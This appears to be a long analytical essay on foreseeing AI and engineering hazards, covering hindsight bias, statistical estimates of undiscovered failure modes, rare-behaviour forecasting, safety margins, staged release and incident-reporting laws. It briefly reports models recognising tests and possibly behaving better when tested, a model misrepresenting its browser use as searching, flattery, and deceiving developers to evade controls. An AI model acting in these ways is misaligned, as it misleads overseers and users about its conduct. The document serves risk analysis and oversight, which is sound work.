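The Tesla crash reaches the strictest grade because the same product had already failed in a similar way. It is the only case that does, partly because the table relies on public evidence. Internal test results and complaint records might show that companies had reason to expect some of the other incidents.

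### Cases that resist a verdict

In the Cruise accident, another driver's car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Its software had wrongly registered a collision from the side. Cruise later recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles.

An STPA team could have written "the car pulls over after a collision when a person is underneath it" as an ordinary answer to the question of when giving a command is dangerous. The team could also have found the incorrect collision report in the fourth step, which looks for false information. But it would have had to include "person under the car" among the conditions it examined. The designers had added the manoeuvre for safety, because a stopped car can cause another crash, so a team might easily have looked only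 at the danger of not moving.

A supporter of the method can reply that people do get trapped under cars, and that a careful human driver would check before moving. This is a good reason to think a strong team would have found the mechanism, but it doesn't show that a typical team would have. Two informed coders could disagree, so "disputed" is a better entry than a forced yes or no.

The courts' test of whether the kind of harm was foreseeable is too broad to help here. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) describes a case in which a court applied it and held a defendant liable for a gasoline explosion set off by a burning rat. By that standard, the Cruise accident becomes "car injures pedestrian", and almost every road accident is foreseeable.

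With the Gemini reply, the difficulty is instead that the cause is unknown, so a coder can't decide whether it was foreseeable. Hostile messages from chatbots were well known by November 2024, and Alphabet had warned investors about harmful content. But Google described the reply only as an example of the nonsensical answers that language models sometimes give.

The Air Canada case has the same gap, since the airline never said what kind of chatbot it used. Preventing a language model from generating a false rule would take different measures from preventing an ordinary program from using an outdated script.

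### How hindsight changes the answer

Everyone who codes an incident knows that it happened. Psychologists have tested what this does to people's judgement.

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) gave students in Israel short accounts of events they were unlikely to know about, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. Some students saw only the account and four possible outcomes. Others also read that one of the outcomes had occurred. Each of these groups read a different outcome, so only one group per event read the true one. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the account.

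Students who had not been told the result gave the British a 34% chance of winning, on average. Those told that the British had won put it at 57%. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The effect was greater for outcomes that had seemed unlikely, as most accidents do beforehand.

On average, being told that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it. Suppose a coder would have given an accident a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) before it happened. Doubling the odds to 2 to 9 raises the chance to about 18%. A coder who counts anything above 15% as foreseeable would then call the accident foreseeable only because they knew it had happened.

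The reported outcome also changed which facts the students thought mattered. Those told of a British victory gave more weight to the statement that British officers had learned caution after early defeats. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Someone coding an AI incident may likewise pick out the one old memo that fits the outcome and pass over hundreds that don't.

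In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they still overestimated what they would have known. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* records two failed replications of this research and one successful one with 890 participants. The 1975 numbers are therefore an unreliable basis for any precise correction, but later studies with different designs also found hindsight bias.

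Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, studied a question much closer to the coding of incidents: whether someone should have taken a precaution. They had 76 Stanford students listen to a half-hour recording, with slides, about a drawbridge in Duluth. The city could pay $100,000 a year for an operator who would raise the bridge in winter if the river threatened to flood. A flood would cost $1,000,000. The students were to apply a rule from American negligence law, under which a precaution is reasonable if

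cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the loss

The operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. One group heard the evidence as a planning hearing, before any flood. The others heard nearly the same evidence as a trial, after a flood had damaged a bakery.

| Group | Said the city should hire, or should have hired, the operator |
|---|---|
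| Before any flood | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| After the flood | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| After the flood, with a warning about hindsight | 14 of 25 (56%) |

More than half of the participants who knew about the flood condemned a decision that three-quarters of those who didn't would have made. The judge's warning about hindsight and request to imagine other outcomes made no measurable difference. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that a trial encourages people to look for someone to blame, which may have added to the effect. The participants were also students deciding alone. However, *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports an experiment in which professional judges also showed the bias.

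These numbers don't show how much a coder of AI incidents would overstate foreseeability. But if knowing the outcome can raise a figure from 24% to 57%, a study in which informed coders called most incidents foreseeable would be weak evidence that they were. The three derivations in the table above are the most vulnerable to this bias, because the person choosing the STPA question already knew the answer. Earlier incidents and published warnings are less vulnerable because they exist whatever the coder thinks, although the coder still chooses which ones to count.

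A better study would give safety engineers only the documents available before a product's release and ask them to list and rank possible harms, without telling them what happened later. The products should include some that never had a serious incident. Otherwise, the engineers would know that every product had one. This would cost far more than labelling news reports, but it would test foresight directly.

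Correcting for hindsight can also go too far. *Hindsight Evidence* argues that an outcome can be evidence of how likely it was. If an agent deletes a customer's database in its first week, the chance of that was probably not one in a million. Fischhoff accepts a similar point. But the outcome shows only that the event was likely, not that anyone could have known this beforehand.

### Accidents that reveal a gap in knowledge

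Downer argues in work on "epistemic accidents" that there is a limit to how much anyone could foresee. Engineers can't test a system in every condition it will meet, so they have to judge which tests are similar enough to real use. Those judgements rest on theories that are themselves only partly tested. Some well-supported beliefs will therefore be false, and even a careful team can't tell which ones, so some accidents would happen even if everyone did their job perfectly.

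Before the accident on Aloha Airlines Flight 243, analysts using the accepted theory of fatigue cracks could have listed "skin tears" in an FMEA and still rated the effect as minor. More meetings or more guide words would not have helped, because the participants would all have believed the same theory.

The best reply is that an accident can be avoidable even when the theory behind it is false. Official investigators of Flight 243 recorded that a passenger had noticed a crack in the fuselage while boarding. Someone could have grounded the aircraft because of that crack without knowing that the theory was wrong. Diligence can also include testing the theory. For example, researchers found emergent misalignment with an experiment that others could have run earlier.

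Downer could answer that nobody had a reason to choose that experiment out of thousands of others, or to treat a small crack as an emergency when the accepted theory implied it was harmless. That seems right about foresight, but the reply is still right about prevention, because a team may be able to prevent an accident whose mechanism it could not have predicted. Under the coding rule, such an accident should get "not shown" for mechanism, even if better inspection would have stopped it.

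None of the nine cases is clearly an epistemic accident. The Gemini reply might be one, but an unexplained failure doesn't prove that an accepted belief was false. Epistemic accidents also can't make up a large share of a record full of repeats. A gap in knowledge can excuse the first incident of its type, and perhaps a few more before the news spreads. If 1,000 incidents belong to 200 failure modes, and each mode was unforeseeable when it first appeared, that excuse covers about 200 incidents. The other 800 or so happened after somebody could have read about the first incident of the same type.

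## Estimating and guarding against hazards that are not on the list

A team can't describe the hazards it has missed, but it can sometimes estimate how many there are or how often they will cause harm. Some of the methods come from biology, where researchers use them to estimate how many animals they haven't caught or how many species they haven't seen. All of the methods rely on assumptions that can easily be false for an AI system. Safeguards such as releasing a product gradually can limit the harm from a hazard that nobody has identified.

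### How many failure modes two searches missed

To estimate the number of deer in a forest, biologists catch some, mark them and let them go. If a quarter of the deer in the next catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the herd. This method is called capture-recapture. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, applied it to inspectors who look for defects in the same document. If one search finds *n*₁ defects, another finds *n*₂, and *m* defects appear in both, the estimated total is

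*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

The same formula works for hazards. Yang and colleagues had 63 failure modes from an FMEA of radiotherapy planning and 33 near misses from staff reports, and 20 appeared in both. The estimated total is 63 × 33 / 20, or about 104 failure modes. The two lists together contained 76, so about 28 had not been found.

The FMEA had listed 20 of the 33 reported problems, or 61%, and the formula assumes that it had also listed 61% of the unreported ones. The real share is probably lower, because some failures are easy for everyone to notice and others are hard. Suppose a process has 100 obvious failure modes and 100 obscure ones, and each of two searches finds half of the obvious ones but only 5% of the obscure ones. Each search finds 55, and about 25 of these are found by both. The formula then gives a total of 121, when the true number is 200. The estimate falls further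 below the true number when the two searches are more likely to miss the same failures.

Real failure modes differ in this way. At the British lung clinic, Gilmore and Rowbottom found that five failure modes accounted for 18 of the 25 incidents that matched the FMEA.

The count of matches is also rough. The formula needs two lists of distinct failure modes, but staff report events, and several events can come from one failure mode. If a stricter reader accepted only 15 of the 20 matches, the estimated total would rise to 139 and the estimated number not yet found would double to 58. The estimate can even be too high if the two searches look for different things, such as when the FMEA team concentrates on severe failures while staff mostly report minor ones.

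Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on real inspections. The estimates tended to be too low and were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. They recommend a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Yang's data come from only two searches, so the figure of 28 is better evidence that the list was incomplete than of how much was missing.

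A new product has no incident reports, so the second list has to come from a second team. The two workshops at the blood-clot clinic listed 72 and 61 risks and shared at most 30, which gives an estimated total of at least 146. The online shop could make the same kind of estimate from two separate analyses of its customer-service agent. But if neither team knows that language models defer to customers who are mistaken, both will miss that hazard, and the close overlap between their lists will make the combined list look nearly complete.

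### How likely the next failure is to be new

The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next incident will be of a type nobody has seen. If *n* is the number of incidents so far and *f*₁ is the number of types that have occurred exactly once, then

chance of a new type ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

If the shop has 200 complaints about its agent, and 12 of them are each the only one of their type, the chance that the next complaint is of a new type is about 12 / 200, or 6%. This is because if you set aside one complaint at random and compared it with the other 199, it would look new only if it was one of those 12.

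As with the share of incidents that count as foreseeable, the result depends on how finely the shop sorts its complaints. It can range from zero, if they all count as "bad answer", to 100%, if each has its own type. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) ran into this problem in *Blind-Spot Mass* with data from wearable motion sensors. The recordings fell into 14 types when sorted by activity alone, and into 78 when also sorted by sensor tilt and movement intensity. With the finer sorting, more of the types had too few examples to rely on.

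*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the estimate to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to software to find flaws. Over a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing on six programs, the estimates became more accurate with more tests, even though the fuzzer chose its inputs partly according to what it had already found. However, the estimates only describe what the fuzzer would find next. Customers and attackers will send different inputs, so they could still be likely to find something new even when the estimate is low.

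Developers also tend to check the estimate repeatedly and stop testing once it looks good. This is risky because the estimate fluctuates, and a developer who checks often enough will eventually see a low figure by luck. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* solves this with an imaginary gambler, who bets that the chance of a new failure is below some limit *u*. After each test, the gambler's money is multiplied by

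1 + λ(*u* − *Z*)

where *Z* is 1 if the test revealed a new type of failure and 0 if it did not, and λ is the size of the bet. With a limit of 10% and λ = 0.5, each test without a new failure multiplies the money by 1.05, and each new failure multiplies it by 0.55. As long as the true chance is 10% or more, the gambler should not expect to make money, and has at most a 5% chance of ever turning one dollar into twenty. A developer can therefore check after every test and stop when the money reaches twenty dollars. This would take 62 tests in a row without a new failure. The full method averages over many gamblers who start at different times and place bets of different sizes.

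The researchers tried the method on records of people using coding agents, in which they had identified 538 types of failure. On average, they needed 3,045 sessions to establish that fewer than one in ten further sessions would contain a new type. That is a lot of testing for a modest assurance, though the assurance is stronger than the simple Good-Turing formula can give.

The assurance holds only if the test sessions resemble real use. Weighting the results can correct for a known difference. If safety questions make up 1% of the shop's conversations but 20% of its tests, each new failure on a safety question counts as one-twentieth of a failure. But the shop can't calculate a weight for a kind of question that its customers haven't asked yet.

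### What a clean set of tests can rule out

Sometimes testers find no failures at all. If each use fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the "rule of three":

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / *n*

After 10,000 tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 3 in 10,000. If people use the system a million times a day, that rate could still mean up to 300 failures a day. To lower that limit to one a day, the developer would need three million tests without a failure.

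The rule covers every failure that the testers would recognise, including types that nobody listed. But if they notice only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6 in 10,000.

The tests must also resemble real use, which is especially doubtful for language models because they can often recognise tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gave records of GPT-5.2's behaviour to another copy of the model and had it pick out the tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from ordinary tests as tests, compared with about 5% of those from real conversations. A model that behaves better when it detects a test could pass 10,000 of them and still fail often with customers. Even without recognising the tests, the shop's agent could pass if all 10,000 questions about heaters were neutral.

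### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

A clean test result doesn't show how close a model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) recover some of this information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by measuring how likely each query is to produce a particular bad answer. One way is to send the same query many times and record the share of bad answers. A query with a 1 in 3,000 chance of producing a bad answer would probably look safe if a tester sent it once.

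They found that the riskiest queries follow a pattern. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. For large *n*, it roughly follows

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *A* × *n*^(−*k*)

where *A* and *k* come from fitting a line to the ten riskiest queries in the test. Suppose −ln *Q* is 8 for the riskiest query in 100 and halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The probabilities are then:

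| Number of queries | −ln *Q* | Chance that the riskiest query produces the bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |

A developer who tested only the first hundred queries would probably see nothing wrong, but could forecast trouble at 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the forecast is much more informative than a report of no failures.

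The method assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the later ones. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the source changes, and they point out that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, while popular models receive billions. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports reliable forecasts for unseen queries, but those queries came from a random split of one collection that included 25 paraphrases of each query, and real customers' queries will differ more from the test set than those did.

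Testers could instead pick queries likely to cause failures and then correct for that choice. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that this approach deliberately causes many failures during testing, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe. It proposes training agents so that their behaviour on a small set of tasks is a good predictor of their worst behaviour on a larger one.

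Such forecasts can't reveal a hazard that is missing from the list, because somebody has to name the bad answer before anyone can measure its probability. They are most useful for hazards that a team has listed but is about to dismiss as too rare to matter.

### Adding a margin for unknown risk

Engineers routinely add a margin to a spacecraft's weight and budget because they expect to have forgotten something. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, propose doing the same for the probability of an accident:

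total risk = known risk × (1 + *M*)

*M* is the ratio of unknown and underestimated risk to known risk, which the researchers estimated from past programmes. A 1982 assessment put the chance of losing a space shuttle's crew at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight. A later analysis, using everything learned from the shuttle's accidents, put the risk on the first flight at about 1 in 12. Just before the Challenger accident, the true risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found at the time, so *M* was about 4.

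The figure for nuclear power is similar. A major American study predicted one core meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2012, three accidents with meltdowns had occurred in about 15,000 reactor-years, roughly four times the predicted rate.

| *M* | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights, and the risk has levelled off | Mature launch systems |
| About 1 | Little time pressure, familiar technology, safety comes first | Early Delta rockets |
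| About 2 | Moderate time pressure, cost matters at least as much as safety | Early Atlas rockets |
| About 4 | Significant time pressure, new technology, cost matters at least as much as safety | Early shuttle flights |
| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, new technology, cost matters much more than safety | Early Soyuz and Molniya rockets |

If *M* = 4, a system whose chance of an accident must not exceed 1 in 1,000 would need a known risk of no more than 1 in 5,000.

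The figures in the table come mostly from rockets, and nobody has established a ratio for AI, though an AI company racing to release a new kind of model seems to belong near the bottom of the table. Benjamin and colleagues also warn against using the figures when analysts have knowingly left out important sources of risk. Most AI hazard analyses don't estimate probabilities, so they have no number for a ratio to multiply.

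The evidence is also weaker for unknown hazards than for underestimated ones. Before the two shuttle accidents, engineers knew that the rubber seals could fail in the cold and that loose foam could damage the spacecraft, but they underestimated both dangers. A margin would have been just as useful in those cases, but the accidents don't show how much risk comes from hazards nobody has thought of.

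The risk of failure for the rockets and the shuttle halved about every 40 flights, as engineers fixed the problems that accidents and failures revealed. An AI developer that replaces its model every few months may lose much of this benefit, because the new model can fail in new ways.

### The "unknown and unsafe" area in driving

The road vehicle standard ISO 21448 (2022) treats undiscovered hazards as a normal part of safety work. It covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, for example when a working camera fails to recognise a pedestrian in unusual clothing. Developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether the vehicle handles them safely. Their task is to reduce both the known unsafe scenarios and the unsafe ones they haven't discovered.

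Engineers can explore the "unknown and unsafe" area by driving on randomly chosen routes, simulating unusual combinations of traffic and weather, and monitoring vehicles after sale. When they discover an unsafe scenario, they add it to the known ones and then change the design or restrict where the car may drive. They also have to argue that the remaining unknown scenarios pose an acceptably low risk. Under the rule of three, they need three million kilometres without a dangerous event to show that a car behaves dangerously no more than once in a million kilometres. If they change the software partway through, they need a reason to think the earlier kilometres still count.

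The shop could copy this approach by having people review a random sample of the agent's conversations, including those that nobody complained about. The shop would have a harder time arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable, because a reviewer can't always recognise a wrong answer as easily as a safety driver recognises a near collision.

### Looking for unlisted behaviour before release

Williams and colleagues describe how OpenAI can do something similar before it releases a model. They take real customer conversations with the previous model, remove the last answer from each, and have the new model write its own. An automated audit then checks the new answers for misbehaviour that isn't on the company's list. Because the conversations are real, nobody has to invent the situations.

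The researchers applied this method to past releases and found that it would have caught a new behaviour in GPT-5.1 before release. The model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers know of no other significant new type of misbehaviour in ordinary ChatGPT use during the period they studied, so the evidence is encouraging but limited. They also ran the audit on conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release and found no new type.

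They were less successful at predicting how common a behaviour would be. They forecast the calculator behaviour in 1.7 per 100,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, but the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute this mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product. The method can also miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 90% chance of containing no examples of it.

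Red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system misbehave, can find failures too rare to appear in a random sample. It works best for unlisted hazards when the testers are free to try anything. Jones and colleagues point out that red teams may find failures that would never come up in practice, or miss serious ones by looking in the wrong place. The number of failures a red team finds is therefore a poor guide to how often customers will encounter them.

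Developers must also be prepared to act on vague warnings. OpenAI, for example, released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite expert testers' doubts about it. An open-ended test is a much better safeguard if its testers can delay a release until somebody has looked into their doubts.

### Releasing slowly and being able to withdraw

The harm from a hazard that testing missed depends partly on how many people use the system before somebody stops it:

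harms before withdrawal = uses per day × harms per use × days until withdrawal

If a system is used a million times a day and causes three harms per 10,000 uses, it causes 1,200 harms in four days. If the developer first releases it to 1% of users, it causes 12 in the same period. A limited first release reduces harm even if nobody foresaw the hazard, as long as somebody notices the harm.

A small release also takes longer to reveal rare problems. At 10,000 uses a day, a harm that occurs once in 100,000 uses will appear about once every ten days. A developer who expands the release after a week without problems may have learned very little, so it makes sense to set the length of each stage by number of uses rather than number of days.

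The developer also has to measure the right thing. OpenAI missed the problem in its small trial of the GPT-4o update partly because users liked being flattered. The shop could make the same mistake by expanding its agent whenever the number of closed tickets rises.

A company can withdraw a model most easily when it runs the model on its own computers and has kept the previous version. OpenAI began restoring the old version of GPT-4o within four days of starting to release the new one. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

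### Duties after release

ISO 14971 requires medical device manufacturers to keep collecting information once a device is in production and in use. Sources include users, installers, maintenance staff, and public reports on similar devices. Manufacturers must consider whether the information reveals a hazard they had not recognised or shows that a risk they had accepted is no longer acceptable. If it does, they must review the risk management file, reassess the risks where necessary, and consider what to do about devices already on the market.

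Laws on AI require some developers to report incidents, but only serious ones. As of December 2026, the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, violations of fundamental rights, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report, ranging from two days for disrupted infrastructure to ten days for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. Its signatories also agree to update their risk assessments when they have reason to think the old ones no longer hold. The Act has a similar reporting duty for makers of high-risk systems, tied to the rules that the Commission proposed to postpone.

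Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the incidents the law lists involve actual harm, such as injuries after a developer loses control of a model. But developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody has been hurt yet, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

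Regulators would learn little about the online shop under either law. An invented refund policy is too minor to report, and the shop does not develop the model. If the agent's advice led to a serious fire, the model's supplier might have to report the fire in the EU, but only if the supplier learned of it and could connect it to the model.

### Whether reports change the list

The best evidence that reports lead to better hazard lists comes from hospitals. In Erlangen, Kornek and colleagues connected the reporting system to the FMEA, which led the department to add 16 new failure modes. The connection probably mattered as much as the reports, because somebody had the job of deciding what to do when a report fitted no existing failure mode.

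There is less evidence for AI. OpenAI discovered the calculator behaviour in GPT-5.1 and then tracked it in its forecasts for GPT-5.4, so at least one developer has added an observed behaviour to its list. Companies also list risks in their warnings to investors, which are a different kind of list, but the companies' own recent incidents explained few of the new entries.

It is too early to judge the reporting laws. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries of the incidents it receives. To show that reporting improves hazard analysis, a developer or regulator would also need to publish what changed afterwards, such as a hazard added to the list and the test that now covers it.

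### Harm that comes too fast, can't be undone or goes unnoticed

Monitoring prompts a response only after some harm has happened, so it is a poor safeguard when even the first harm is unacceptable. An agent that can delete a database may do so in seconds, before anyone reads an alert. If it sends a customer's medical details to a stranger, the company can switch it off but can't undo the disclosure.

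Other harms never come to the attention of the people who could respond, and the refunds lost through closed tickets may be among them. A customer who leaves a heater under a blanket on the agent's advice may not have a fire for months, and by then nobody may connect the fire to the advice. In these cases, the number of days until withdrawal in the formula above could be very large, and releasing the agent slowly would reduce the harm but not reveal it.

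Testing has a related limit. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns* points out that results from a sample can't put an upper bound on expected harm if an extremely unlikely event could do unlimited damage. Suppose one failure costs a customer $10 and happens in 3 out of every 10,000 conversations, which averages less than a cent per conversation. Another happens once in ten million conversations and causes a billion dollars of damage, which averages $100 per conversation. A million test conversations would reveal the first failure about 300 times and would probably not reveal the second.

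For harms like these, the developer has to restrict what the system can do before anything goes wrong. The shop can cap the agent's total daily refunds, hold large payments for an hour, and keep a backup that the agent has no permission to change. The cap limits the loss whether the agent misreads a policy, is tricked, or fails in a way nobody has seen before. But somebody still has to recognise that the agent can spend money, and there is no similar cap for advice about a heater.
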